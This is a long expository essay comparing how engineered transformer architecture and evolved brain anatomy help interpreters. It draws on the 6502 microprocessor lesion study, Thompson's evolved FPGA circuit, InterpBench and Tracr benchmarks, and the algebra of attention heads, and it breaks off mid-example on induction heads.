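# Engineered architecture and evolved anatomy as guides to interpreting transformers and emulated brains

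## What an interpreter knows before looking inside

A neural network is a large set of simple units that pass signals to one another and together turn inputs into outputs. Brains are neural networks whose units are living cells, while the programs behind current language models are neural networks whose units do arithmetic. An interpreter is a researcher who tries to explain what computation a network performs and which of its parts perform it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares this work to recovering human-readable source code from a compiled program.

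Nobody writes source code for what a language model learns. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* explains that researchers have no idea how to choose good values for the billions of numbers inside such a model. They start with random values, and over trillions of attempts at guessing the next word, a training algorithm adjusts them to make the right guess a little more likely. Engineers design the network's architecture and training procedure, but not what training produces inside it.

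An interpreter benefits a good deal from prior knowledge, which here means whatever they know about how a system is built before recording its activity or disturbing its parts. For a language model, this knowledge comes from the engineers' specifications. The brain evolved without a specification, so prior knowledge of it comes from anatomy, which has been studied for more than a century and is still incompletely known. It is not obvious which kind of knowledge is more useful to an interpreter.

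### The parts of a transformer

Current language models share a network design, the transformer. It takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a running list of numbers for each token. Interpreters call this list the residual stream. A transformer has many layers (GPT-3, a model from 2020, has 96), and each layer computes something from the residual stream and adds the result back in. Write $r(t)$ for the stream at token position $t$. Leaving aside a rescaling step, one layer does this:

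$$r'(t) = r(t) + \sum_h \text{head}_h(t), \qquad r''(t) = r'(t) + \text{MLP}(r'(t))$$

The sum runs over the layer's attention heads. An attention head picks out some token positions, takes some of what their streams hold, and adds it to the stream at position $t$. Only attention heads can move information between positions, since the MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on each position separately. Each of the MLP's hidden units, called MLP neurons, takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the stream, passes it through a simple nonlinear function, and adds its own contribution back. According to Elhage and colleagues, the stream typically has hundreds to tens of thousands of dimensions, a head often works in just 64 or 128 of them, and one MLP layer usually has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions.

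The weights are the numbers that determine how strongly each component responds to the others. Training sets them, and they stay fixed afterward. Activations, the outputs of the components, change with every input. The training objective is the quantity that training raises or lowers, which for a language model is mainly its error in predicting the next token.

### The parts of a brain

A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, according to the Stanford Emerging Technology Review (2026). A neuron receives signals through its branches, called dendrites, and when their combined effect is strong enough, it sends a brief electrical pulse, called a spike, down a long fibre called the axon. Neurons connect at junctions called synapses, which a 2026 memo, *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, numbers at 170 trillion. A synapse may excite or inhibit the next neuron, strongly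 or weakly, and this strength is the closest thing a brain has to a weight in an artificial network. The likeness is loose, because an artificial neuron computes a weighted sum and applies a fixed function to it, whereas a living neuron has a rich chemistry and distinct functional units within a single cell, as *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) points out.

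Anatomists classify brain tissue at several scales. A cell type is a class of neurons with similar gene expression, shape or connections, such as neurons that release the transmitter dopamine. The cerebral cortex, the folded outer part of the brain, has its cells in stacked sheets called cortical layers, which are unrelated to the layers of a transformer. Regions are areas that researchers distinguish by structure or function, such as the visual cortex at the back of the head, or the fusiform face area, which responds more to faces than to other objects. A connectome is a map of which neurons connect to which, usually with the number of synapses.

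The inventory does not include a training objective. As He and colleagues observe, no objective function for the brain is known in advance, so neuroscientists have had to use careful studies of behaviour to work out what the brain's parts are for.

### What a brain emulation would be

A brain emulation would be a simulation of a particular brain, built from a scan and detailed enough to reproduce that brain's behaviour. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, add that the model must produce this behaviour through the same internal causes as the original, at some chosen level of detail. They contrast this with a language model trained on somebody's diary, which may write convincingly in the diarist's style. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, the language model will most likely invent one, whereas an emulation would retrieve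 the memory or report that there was none. The most demanding end of their scales for grading brain models includes a complete connectome with verified synapses, diverse cell types, and connections that grow and disappear over time.

The *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* memo divides the work of emulating a brain into scanning and functionalization. Scanning records which neurons in one brain connect, through which synapses, and how strongly. Functionalization establishes the rules by which neurons compute and change. Researchers do not yet have enough of both for any animal. They have had the connectome of the roundworm *C. elegans* for nearly four decades, but the most advanced simulation of the whole worm reproduces only its basic movements and cannot learn. For the mouse, the largest densely reconstructed volume is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex. The memo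 puts a human emulation in the mid-2040s at the earliest, unless far more capable AI arrives first and speeds up the work.

A human emulation is therefore a thought experiment for now. It is useful because it separates access to a brain from knowledge of how the brain works. Interpreters could read, change and rerun every part, as they can with a transformer, but they would know no more neuroscience than before, apart from what building the emulation had taught them.

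### Six advantages, and how many an emulation would share

Chris Olah, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic and an early figure in interpreting artificial networks, wrote in *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021) that he was sometimes struck by how much easier his job was than a neuroscientist's, and he gave six reasons.

An interpreter of an artificial network can record every neuron's response to millions of stimuli, without noise, and return later to find the same neurons unchanged. Zanichelli and colleagues report that nobody has yet recorded more than 90 percent of the neurons in a living brain at once at single-neuron resolution, in any species. Neuroscientists can switch some neurons on or off with light (optogenetics), but an interpreter can silence any artificial neuron, force it to any value or rewrite a single connection. Olah cites researchers who removed trees and windows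 from generated images by switching off neurons, and others who made a game-playing agent unable to see one kind of enemy while leaving its other skills intact. An emulation would allow both recording and intervention without limit.

The next advantage Olah lists is feature visualization. The interpreter starts with random noise as the input and repeatedly adjusts it to make a chosen neuron fire more. Anything that appears in the final image is there because it made the neuron fire, which helps to distinguish a detector of dog heads from a detector of ears. The method needs gradients, which measure how each small change to the input would alter the neuron's response. Gradients are hard to obtain for spiking neurons, but Zanichelli and colleagues describe simulation software that computes gradients automatically, so feature visualization could probably be used on an emulation too.

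Interpreters can also all study the same network. Olah gives the example of InceptionV1, an image classifier in which he and his collaborators know that unit 4c:447 detects cars. A neuroscientist who finds an interesting neuron soon loses it, because probes come out and animals die. An emulation is a file, so laboratories could share it. However, researchers who know what 4c:447 detects in one copy of InceptionV1 can infer little about the unit at the same address in a newly trained network. Findings from a shared emulation of one person's brain would have the same limit, unless researchers could match parts of that brain to parts of others.

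Olah describes a further advantage: "Not only do you have the connectome, you have the weights!" From a connectome alone, a neuroscientist cannot tell how strong each connection is, or even whether it excites or inhibits. An emulation would need this information to run, so its interpreters would again have the same advantage. Olah adds that interpreters of artificial networks also know how each neuron computes its output, so they could in principle reason through the whole network. They know this because the network was designed. An emulation's programmers would know the rules in its code just as exactly, but they could know those rules without knowing how closely they match the behavior of the cells.

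The remaining advantage, weight-tying, comes entirely from design. In a convolutional network such as InceptionV1, engineers make many neurons use the same weights on different patches of the image, so an interpreter who understands one understands them all. Olah compares about 150 million neurons in the first visual area of the human cortex with about 1,000 distinct ones in the early part of InceptionV1. Transformers also reuse weights, because they apply the same heads and MLP neurons at every token position. Full access to a brain would not give an interpreter this advantage. Cell types may be a partial substitute, though two neurons of the same type fit a common description without sharing weights.

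Olah mentions, as a bonus, that he could experiment on artificial networks without having to ask whether the benefit justified an animal's suffering. That advantage would hardly apply to an emulated mouse, let alone an emulated person. The access might also be expensive. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* estimates that a human emulation would cost $20,000 to $80,000 an hour and run at up to about five times real time. Showing it a million pictures for one second each would take 278 hours of brain time, so a recording session that is routine for an image classifier would cost at least a million dollars, even at the lowest price and highest speed.

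These are limits on how much access researchers could afford. They do not alter the main result of going through the list, which is that nearly all of it concerns access. Olah was making much the same case five years later. In a keynote to Cosyne, a large computational neuroscience conference, he told the audience that language models are easier to study than brains. The neuroscientist who recounts the talk in *What's going on in computational neuroscience nowadays?* (2026) agreed, and the reasons given there are that one has all the weights, can freeze and reset the model, and can run far more tests than on a mouse. (The talk did not go over well, by this account. Many in the room wanted to understand animals, and an easier intelligent system was beside the point.)

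Full access to a model's internals has not produced a full explanation of how it works. Quanta Magazine compares what interpreters have to a perfect map of a person's brain with an electrode on every neuron, but notes that these numbers do not amount to an explanation. Models sometimes contain several clusters of components that do exactly the same thing, and when one part is switched off, others may take over its work. The survey *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) finds that current methods typically explain only a narrow subset of a model's capabilities, prompts or neurons. A 2017 experiment on a microprocessor had already suggested that complete data on a machine can fail to reveal how it works. If interpreters had equal access to a transformer and an emulated brain, then much of the difference in how well they could explain the two would depend on what they knew beforehand.

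### The dispute over giant matrices

The 2023 LessWrong post *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices* addressed this difference. Critics of deep learning had been calling its products giant inscrutable matrices, and some wanted AI built from more legible components. The post replied that probably nothing more legible is available, since every general intelligence so far, natural or artificial, has consisted of huge numbers of simple connected units. It argued that among such systems, synchronous matrix operations are by far the easiest to understand, because everything happens in uniform steps. Neurons that signal through the timing of their spikes would be far harder to understand, as would a physical device in which even reading the strength of a synapse is a major undertaking.

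An interpreter could read an emulation's synaptic strengths from memory, so the complaint about reading synapses would no longer apply. The complaint about timing would remain, because even if the interpreter could halt the emulation at any instant, the spikes would still arrive at irregular moments, and their meaning might depend on when they arrived.

The post also claimed that language models are hard to interpret because of what they learn rather than how they are built. A model that predicts all of human writing has to represent much of what humans write about, so any other design that predicted as well would be just as hard to interpret. This is plausible, and it applies to brains too. But the post dismissed the role of structure too quickly. One commenter in the *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices* thread, who accepted the main thesis, objected that the models really are awkward inside,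 citing superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by overlapping them. The post's author conceded that the tone had been too cheerful.

Nathan Helm-Burger, a commenter who had spent years studying the brain, accepted everything the post said against biological neurons but argued that brains are easier to interpret at the level of the whole system, because their modules stay in place. The substantia nigra, a small structure deep in the brain, does a specific, hardwired job and sits in mostly the same place in different people and even in different species. He attributed this to the way brains grow. Genes lay down the long-range wiring before birth, and afterwards a neuron can shift its connections only slightly. He pictured a neuron the size of a house in San Diego whose axon ends in one neighbourhood of Manhattan. The axon can connect to different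 buildings nearby, but it can never move to Washington. That is why everyone's visual cortex is at the back of the head. He thought it was also why a person could not hide fear from a scientist with implanted electrodes by moving the activity elsewhere in the brain. Another commenter added that in a deep network a function can settle anywhere, spread over several layers or exist in duplicate, and will turn up in a different place after retraining.

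The reply was that artificial networks also have completely fixed wiring. Training changes only the strengths of their connections, yet they can learn to do very different things, so fixed wiring in the cortex is weak evidence that its functions are fixed. Helm-Burger said he was working on an answer that would compare how far a neuron's influence reaches with how far a transformer parameter's does, but he did not give it in that exchange.

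The rejoinder is logically right, since a transformer is itself a fixed diagram with adjustable strengths, and the same diagram can serve for translation or chess. But Helm-Burger's case also rests on the observation that certain functions appear in the same places from person to person, which the rejoinder does not address. He and colleagues list several examples, including the face area and a set of language regions, and suggest that functions may be easier to localise in brains than in artificial networks if biological learning acts more locally. They also warn that some regions serve many functions. How far the regularity extends is an empirical question.

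### How parts operate, and which part does what

The two sides were to some extent talking about different things. The post was about the rule each unit uses to turn its inputs into an output. Helm-Burger was talking about which part of the system performs which function. An interpreter can know a great deal about one and almost nothing about the other.

An interpreter knows exactly what operation each part of a transformer performs, but not what function most of them serve. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical account of deep learning, calls neurons and attention heads "architectural coordinates" because the design specifies them, and treats features, the things a model represents, as hypotheses that need evidence. In 2021, Elhage and colleagues knew the exact equation of the MLP layers but still reported that they were "much harder to get traction on" than the attention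 heads.

A component's position within a transformer layer reveals little about its function. Swapping two MLP neurons in the same layer, along with all their connections, leaves the model's computation unchanged. The same is true of two attention heads in one layer, because their outputs are added together. The design therefore gives training no reason to put a function in one slot rather than another. The residual stream has even more freedom, since one can rotate the whole space and adjust the weights to match without changing the model's behaviour. *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?* (Whittington and Dorrell, 2026) describes these freedoms as symmetries and argues that biology breaks them. Long axons take up space and energy, so neurons with similar jobs tend to cluster. Cell types differ in the genes they express and the transmitters they use, so one cannot stand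 in for another. A neuron's location and type therefore give some information about its function before anyone records its activity.

Brain scientists are correspondingly weaker on operation. They can say which patch of cortex responds to faces, but *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* calls the rules by which its synapses change over hours and days the critical uncertainty for emulation. The memo's distinction between scanning and functionalization is close to the one drawn here but not the same, because someone with a perfect scan and perfect rules could run a brain without knowing what any particular neuron in it was for.

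### Traction

The value of prior knowledge depends on how far it narrows the possible explanations, how well it predicts function before measurement, and whether it carries over to another individual or model.

Whittington and Dorrell treat narrowing the most carefully. They separate details that constrain an algorithm from details that merely serve whatever algorithm is running. In a computer, the chemical treatment of the silicon is vital but rules out no program, while finite memory rules out many. They think surprisingly few facts about the brain constrain its algorithms. Two important ones are that firing rates cannot fall below zero and that firing uses energy. Suppose two neurons have to represent two independent quantities. Without these constraints, each neuron may carry any mixture of the two. With them, the arrangement that uses the least energy is one quantity per neuron, which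 makes single neurons much easier to read. Whittington and Dorrell concede that their thesis is "a long way from substantiated", above all in areas such as vision, where nobody knows the algorithm or, often, even the task.

An interpreter can easily test a prediction by writing it down before measuring. An interpreter who learns that a component is an attention head can predict that it moves information between token positions, but not what information it moves. A surgeon about to place an electrode at the back of the skull can predict that the cells there will respond to light.

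Interpreters have to start again with each new system unless what they learned from earlier ones carries over. The equations of a transformer hold exactly for every model of the same design, but the label on unit 4c:447 applies only to the network that contains it.

Prior knowledge can rule out many possible mechanisms without showing what a particular component does, while other knowledge can predict what a component responds to but reveal much less about its mechanism. A transformer's equations severely limit the computations it could be performing, but they do not distinguish one MLP neuron from its neighbour. In the brain, the label "face area" predicts what will excite that tissue in most people, but it leaves many possibilities for how the tissue tells one face from another.

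## Tests on machines whose workings are already known

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tested what full access to a machine reveals without knowledge of its design. They took a chip that engineers understand completely and studied it as if it were an animal's brain. They could observe every connection and signal, and break any part. They used the textbook account of how the chip works mainly to judge their results.

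### A games chip as a laboratory animal

The chip was the MOS 6502, which ran the Apple I, the Commodore 64 and an Atari games console. An earlier team had stripped the casing, photographed the silicon through a microscope and traced the wiring of its 3,510 transistors, the tiny switches that make up a processor. A simulator built from that tracing gives the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire. Jonas and Kording treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's "behaviours". The simulator was too slow for anyone to play them. Each game ran for ten simulated seconds, which covered little more than starting up.

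An engineering student would explain the 6502 roughly as follows. The game is a list of instructions in memory. The processor fetches each instruction, decodes it and carries it out in step with a clock signal, for instance by sending the contents of two registers (one-byte stores) to an adder. The adder is made of logic gates, each built from a few transistors. Jonas and Kording wanted to know whether the standard methods of neuroscience would lead towards an account like this.

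They began with the wiring, using an algorithm for sorting neurons into cell types that they introduced in *Automatic discovery of cell types and microcircuitry from neural connectomics* (2014). In the part of the chip that holds three of the registers, the algorithm found groups of transistors that a computer architect would recognise. One group stores digital states, two others mostly invert signals, and another controls how the registers exchange data with a shared line. They presented this as a success in 2014, but by 2017 they were calling it "superficially impressive", because the chip has only one physical type of transistor and the groups reflect a mixture of local and wider wiring. They had also needed the original schematics to work out what each group does.

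Next they damaged the chip one transistor at a time. They forced the transistor's input high, so that it stayed on, and checked whether each game still got as far as drawing its first frame. Damage to 1,565 transistors made no difference, while damage to 1,560 stopped all three games. Another 200 transistors were necessary for two of the games, and 186 for just one. (These counts add up to 3,511, one more than the chip has.)

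A neuroscientist who found one of those 186 might well call it a Donkey Kong transistor. It would be true that the game does not start without it, but the label would be wrong, because the transistors make up adders and other simple circuits that serve whatever program is running. If one game uses a circuit during start-up in a way that the other two do not, damage to that circuit stops only that game. Jonas and Kording thought the pattern was unlikely to hold for other games.

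A little knowledge of the design would have prevented the mistake. An interpreter who knew that the processor reads instructions from memory and executes them using shared registers would expect all games to use the same hardware. They would take a lesion that stops only one game as a clue to which instructions that game uses. If they also knew that the chip contains an adder, they could look for it by running a program that only adds and seeing which faults produce wrong sums. Jonas and Kording suggest both searching for known parts such as adders and controlling the exact code the chip runs.

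Recordings were just as misleading. The researchers counted each switch from off to on as a spike and found transistors whose spike rate depended strongly on the brightness of the last pixel drawn, much as a visual neuron's rate can depend on a stimulus. None of the five transistors they displayed directly helped set brightness. They suspected that these transistors were reflecting differences between stages of the game. They also averaged activity over patches of the chip, as electrodes and scanners do with brain tissue, and found rhythms that varied from patch to patch and looked much like real brain signals. Anyone who knows that the chip has a clock and repeats its operations will expect rhythms and be less likely to assume that each frequency has a purpose.

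Two further methods did somewhat better. Granger causality tests whether one region's past activity helps to predict another's future activity, beyond what the second region's own past predicts. It correctly indicated that the registers influence the accumulator, a register used in arithmetic, but in Pitfall it missed the influence in the other direction. This partial success was due in part to recording from patches that corresponded to known circuits. Dimensionality reduction compressed the activity of all the transistors into six underlying signals. Some closely matched the two phases of the clock, and another matched the signal that switches the chip between reading and writing memory. Jonas and Kording could identify these as real features of the machine because they had 25 known signals to compare them with. Without that list they would have had regular oscillations of unknown purpose,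 like many already found in brains.

### Whether the chip was a fair test

Jonas and Kording accept much of the objection that a brain is not a microprocessor. Neurons are analogue, slow and massively parallel, and a typical neuron has far more inputs than a transistor. A small team designed the 6502 over a few years, whereas the brain evolved. But they argue that brains also have rhythms that may act as clocks, and modules that can change what they send and receive. They also question whether brain areas are more specialised than patches of a chip, and so better suited to these methods, because researchers who look closely at an area tend to find very diverse responses, even in the first visual area. Lesions should be harder to interpret in a brain, because other regions can take over from a damaged one.

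This is a good reply to the assumption that the methods must work on brains because they produce orderly results there. It is a weaker guide to how well brain scientists would do with full access. Jonas and Kording say the chip should be easier to analyse than a brain partly because it has only one type of transistor, while a brain has hundreds of types of neuron. But variety can be a clue to function, as Whittington and Dorrell argued, and 3,510 identical transistors provide much less of it.

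Stanford's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* raises a different difficulty. Engineers can describe a chip as a hierarchy of modules, but nobody knows what the brain's modules are, or whether a hierarchy would summarise it. If it would not, interpreters of an emulation could fail the test Jonas and Kording set simply because there is no hierarchical description to find.

*The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) concludes that the chip study had enough data but lacked a prior theory of which structures perform which roles. That seems mostly right, though better experiments would also have helped. Jonas and Kording acknowledge that their methods were "classic" ones, and starting up three games exercises only some of what a processor can do. Still, better experiments also depend on some theory, since a researcher has to suspect that the machine adds before writing a program that isolates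 addition.

### Selection working on engineered parts

Engineers designed the 6502 at every level. In 1996 Adrian Thompson, at the University of Sussex, used an evolutionary search to arrange engineered parts into a circuit. *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997) describes the experiment. Thompson used a field-programmable gate array, a chip whose cells can each compute various logic functions and pass signals to their neighbours, depending on bits written to its memory. The search set the 1,800 bits that controlled a ten-by-ten corner of the chip. The circuit had to hold its output at five volts for one of two tones, at 1 and 10 kilohertz, and at zero for the other. It had no clock, and its cells reacted in nanoseconds, whereas the slower tone took a millisecond per cycle.

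The search began with 50 random settings. A computer loaded each one onto the real chip, played it ten half-second bursts of tone, and scored how far the average output voltage differed between the two tones. It bred the next generation mainly from the better performers, recombining and mutating their bits. No circuit in the first generation could do the task. By about generation 4,100, the best one did it perfectly, as far as Thompson could see on an oscilloscope. The run took two to three weeks.

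Thompson then tried to find out which cells mattered. He traced every path that led to the output, which let him discard about half the connections and cells. A program then fixed the outputs of randomly chosen cells at constant values, keeping each change only if performance held up. This left 32 cells that could not be fixed without hurting performance, and several of them had no path to the output. One cell's own output went nowhere, yet fixing it badly damaged performance. Thompson suggested that such cells affected their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic coupling.

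Later probing partly explained the stray cells. They lie on or beside the routes of signals whose timing is critical, and interfering with them seems to alter small delays. How the circuit measures time remained unexplained. When the input goes high, activity in its feedback loops stops within tens of nanoseconds and does not resume until the input drops. Yet within 200 nanoseconds of the drop, the output reflects how long the input had been high. Neither a digital simulation of the circuit nor a copy built from separate chips reproduced this behaviour.

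The manufacturer's description of each cell as a logic gate was accurate for the intended uses. A gate is a small group of transistors that behaves like logic only under certain conditions, such as having time to settle before its inputs change. Thompson explains that human designers accept such restrictions because they would otherwise have to calculate the physics of every piece of metal and silicon at once. Instead, they break a system into parts, limit how the parts can interact, and repeat this at higher levels. The search measured only output voltage, so nothing kept it within those limits.

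When Thompson moved the best circuit to another region of the same chip, its score fell by about 7 percent. Another member of the population worked almost perfectly there, and a further 100 generations of evolution restored full performance. Evolved circuits can be hard to understand even when they don't exploit stray physical effects. Salon's *When machines breed* (2004) reports that Jon Bird and Paul Layzell, who evolved electronic oscillators, often could not work out even the designs that kept to the rules.

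Training a transformer, like Thompson's search, rewards outputs and leaves the internal arrangement free. But a transformer is software, so one component can affect another only through the arithmetic in the code. Its interpreters therefore have a complete diagram of its connections, even if training uses those connections in untidy ways. Neuroscientists cannot assume that their diagram of a brain is complete, because transmitters, for example, diffuse beyond the synapses that release them. An emulation would have a complete diagram of its own connections, but it might fail as the simulation of Thompson's circuit did if its builders left out an influence that the original brain depended on.

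### Transformers compiled from programs

Researchers who interpret language models have since built test systems better suited to their problem than an old games chip. RASP is a small programming language whose operations correspond to things a transformer can do, and *Tracr* (2023) introduced a compiler that turns RASP programs into transformer weights. One such program computes, at each position, the fraction of tokens so far that were the letter x. Given c, x, a, it returns 0, 1/2, 1/3. In the compiled transformer, an MLP in the first layer marks each x, and an attention head in the second layer averages the marks. Researchers can apply an interpretability method to the weights alone and then check the result against the program.

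Compiled transformers, however, are unnaturally tidy, since most of their weights are zero and they have no superposition. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, therefore trained new transformers to carry out the compiled programs in a messier, more natural way. During training, they ran the model on one input while replacing a component's activation with its activation on another input. The model's answer had to change exactly as the program's would if the matching variable changed. They also swapped activations in the same way in components with no role in the program and penalised any effect on the answer, because earlier training of this kind had let such components contribute to the answer unnoticed. The resulting benchmark has 86 models, all but one of which implement compiled programs.

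Gupta and colleagues used 16 of these models to compare methods that search automatically for a circuit, meaning the components and connections that perform a task. One method, ACDC, removes connections and tests the effect. It clearly beat subnetwork probing, although the two had looked about equally good when researchers judged them against circuits worked out by hand. Another method, which estimates each connection's importance from gradients, did poorly in its basic form, but a refined version matched ACDC. The team suspected that the basic form did poorly because their training had left the models with unusually small gradients. When they replaced activations with zeros, components outside the supposedly known circuits also affected the output. They took this as a possible sign that the circuits are "not entirely true", or else that zeroing is an unreliable test.

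Interpreters usually choose between candidate circuits by a faithfulness score, which measures how closely the output still matches the intact model's when all signals from outside the circuit are replaced. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested the score on ten InterpBench models and on four tasks in pretrained language models. They compared circuits of equal size and counted how often the circuit with the better score agreed less often with the intact model on unseen prompts. Among circuits that automatic methods had found in the pretrained models, this happened in 13 to 24 percent of pairs, even when the replacement signals came from ordinary prompts. Errors could be far worse when the signals were replaced with zeros. In one model with a known mechanism, the worse circuit had the better score in 72 percent of comparisons between the true circuit and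 an altered one, and in those cases it agreed with the intact model 61 percentage points less often on average than the other circuit did.

Geng and colleagues blame the test, because replacing signals from outside the circuit gives the remaining components inputs they would not normally receive. A transistor stuck on creates much the same problem for the rest of a chip. Restoring some of the normal signals reversed 96 of 100 persistent errors they had selected. One weakness is that their own measure of which circuit is better also relies on replaced signals, but the true InterpBench circuits score at least 97 percent on it.

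After finding a circuit, researchers still have to work out what its parts do. Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on this task in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, using 84 InterpBench circuits with 163 components in total. The agents were told which components mattered and had to observe each one, propose a role for it, and test the proposal by intervening. With five labels to choose from, they labelled 67 to 79 percent of the components correctly, depending on the underlying language model. Always choosing the most common label would have scored 44 percent. Describing the roles in writing was harder, with average scores between 0.25 and 0.59 out of 1. The stronger models' first hypotheses usually fitted what they had observed, and more of the failures came from incomplete tests and code that crashed. Newer models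 may well do better.

The same team also tested models on a circuit that adds three numbers in Llama-3-8B, an ordinary trained language model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 described eight of the ten components correctly. Gemini 3.1 Pro described only one correctly, although it had been the best of the four models at working out the overall task in the benchmark. Gemini often mistook signals that merely correlated with the answer for causes, the same mistake one could make about the brightness-tuned transistors.

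When Khan and colleagues let a general coding agent work without their procedure, it intervened on the model in only 15 of 31 cases. In four others, it guessed the task from the examples and never loaded the model. Such guesses can identify the task correctly without explaining the mechanism. *Same Function, Different Mechanism* (2026) describes two RASP programs that detect an "a" followed by a "b". One applies a single rule to the pair, while the other checks each letter separately and combines the results. The transformers compiled from these programs gave matching outputs at all 98 positions in the 30 possible sequences of up to four letters.

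These tests don't provide known answers for the models people actually use. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) reports no established way to obtain provably correct circuits for real-world transformers. Even artificial transformers with known circuits were hard to produce, and only 8 of 30 new candidates passed the check that training had reproduced the intended program. As a compromise, *Tracr-Injection* (2025) proposes training a compiled algorithm into a pretrained language model, so that a largely unknown system contains one known mechanism. According to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), it is still an open question whether explanations of mechanism have an objective right answer.

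In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) went in the opposite direction, from trained weights to a program. They rewrote each transformer as an equivalent RASP program, then used interventions to reduce it to a small part that was enough for the task. Because RASP's operations come from the transformer's architecture, the search was limited to explanations that a transformer could carry out. Knowledge of the design could have narrowed the explanations considered for the 6502 in the same way. The method often recovered simple, readable programs, but the transformers were small, their tasks were algorithmic or involved formal languages, and the successes came from models that also worked on inputs longer than those in training.

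## The exact equations of a transformer and the approximate ones of a brain

A transformer's equations limit the explanations an interpreter has to consider. Interpreters can also rewrite the equations, because much of the arithmetic is addition and matrix multiplication, which they can regroup on paper without changing the output. Some groupings are far easier to read than the one in the code.

Elhage and colleagues worked out the most useful groupings in 2021, mainly for small transformers with attention heads but no MLP layers. They acknowledged that little of the mathematics was new. In *Attention is not all you need* (2021), Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas had already written an attention network as a sum of paths to prove a theorem about it. Elhage and colleagues used the same algebra to interpret trained weights. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) describes mechanistic interpretability as having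 "coalesced around" their view of the transformer.

### Adding up the residual stream

Every component adds its output to the residual stream, and a later component can remove something only by adding its negative. The stream at token position $i$ is therefore always a sum:

$$x_i = e_i + \sum_c c_i$$

Here $e_i$ is the token's embedding, the list of numbers the model looks up for that token, and $c_i$ is the output at position $i$ of each head or MLP layer so far. After the last layer, the model multiplies the stream by a matrix $W_U$ to get a score for every token in its vocabulary. Multiplying a sum by a matrix gives the same result as multiplying each part and then adding, so an interpreter can split any token's score exactly into contributions from the embedding and each component, leaving aside the rescaling step.

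By the same reasoning, if an early layer writes to the stream through a matrix $W_O^1$ and a much later layer reads from it through $W_I^2$, the early layer's direct effect on the later one is the product $W_I^2 W_O^1$. Elhage and colleagues call these products virtual weights, because they act like connections between layers that the engineers didn't connect directly.

Virtual weights also get around the stream's lack of preferred axes. If a matrix $R$ rotates the whole space, the rotation cancels in the product, because $(W_I^2 R^{-1})(R W_O^1) = W_I^2 W_O^1$. Halfway through a 50-layer model, about 100 times as many MLP neurons have written to the stream as it has dimensions. Their outputs must therefore overlap in it (in superposition), which is another reason to prefer the products to the stream itself.

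### Where to look and what to copy

An attention head computes a value $W_V x_j$ at each position $j$, takes a weighted average of these values, and multiplies the result by $W_O$. Write $A_{ij}$ for the weight that position $i$ gives to position $j$. In one line, the head's output is

$$h(x)_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j, \qquad \text{or} \qquad h(x) = (A \otimes W_O W_V)\cdot x$$

The symbol $\otimes$ means that $A$ mixes information across positions while $W_O W_V$ acts on the vector at each position. The weights in $A$ come from scores:

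$$s_{ij} = x_i^T W_Q^T W_K\, x_j$$

A function called softmax turns each position's scores into positive weights that add up to one.

The code has four matrices per head, but they affect the result only through two products. $W_{QK} = W_Q^T W_K$ determines which tokens the head attends to, and $W_{OV} = W_O W_V$ determines what it copies from them. An interpreter can study the two products separately. If the interpreter runs the model once, records the attention pattern $A$, and holds it fixed, the head's output becomes a linear function of its input. In a model with only attention heads, the scores for the next token then become a linear function of the tokens in the prompt.

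### Small models written out as paths

A transformer with no layers converts each token to its embedding with a matrix $W_E$ and then straight to scores, so the whole model is $W_U W_E$. It can only learn which token tends to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack". With one layer of attention heads, the model is a product of three factors, which the interpreter can multiply out:

$$(\text{Id} \otimes W_U)\Big(\text{Id} + \sum_h A^h \otimes W_{OV}^h\Big)(\text{Id} \otimes W_E) = \text{Id} \otimes W_U W_E + \sum_h A^h \otimes W_U W_{OV}^h W_E$$

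Each term on the right is a complete path from input tokens to output scores. The direct path is the zero-layer model again. In each of the other terms, $W_U W_{OV}^h W_E$ is a table of how much attending to one token raises the score of another. A similar table from $W_{QK}$ shows which tokens attend to which. For example, when the current token is "in" and "keep" appears earlier, a head may attend to "keep" and raise the score of "mind".

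The algebra also predicts a mistake. The copying table has no entry for the current token, so a head that promotes both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also promote "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Elhage and colleagues often found such errors in their models' weights. Knowing the form of the equation in advance narrows the possible explanations, because it rules out a head that gets all four phrases right by itself.

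"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" concludes that for one-layer models "there's no longer any algorithmic mystery", but qualifies this. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, each head has a copying table of 2.5 billion entries. A researcher can look up any entry, as in a large database, without being able to summarise the table.

Multiplying out a two-layer model with 12 heads per layer gives 169 terms, one for the direct path, 24 for paths through a single head, and 144 for paths through a pair of heads. A pair acts like an extra head with its own attention pattern, $A^{h_2}A^{h_1}$, although the code contains no such component. To test whether these pairs mattered, Elhage and colleagues recorded the attention patterns and reran the model several times, each time replacing every head's output with the one saved from the previous run. This limited how many heads information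 could pass through in succession. The pairs contributed little to the predictions of the model they examined.

### An induction head on a repeated phrase

Heads can also work together when an earlier head changes where a later one attends. If a prompt mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends with "Aunt", a two-layer model can complete it by copying "Sally", using a previous-token head $P$ in the first layer and an induction head $I$ in the second.

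The previous-token head attends one position back wherever it is. At "Sally" it copies information from "Aunt", so the stream there becomes

$$x_{\text{Sally}} = e_{\text{Sally}} + W_{OV}^P\, e_{\text{Aunt}} + \dots$$

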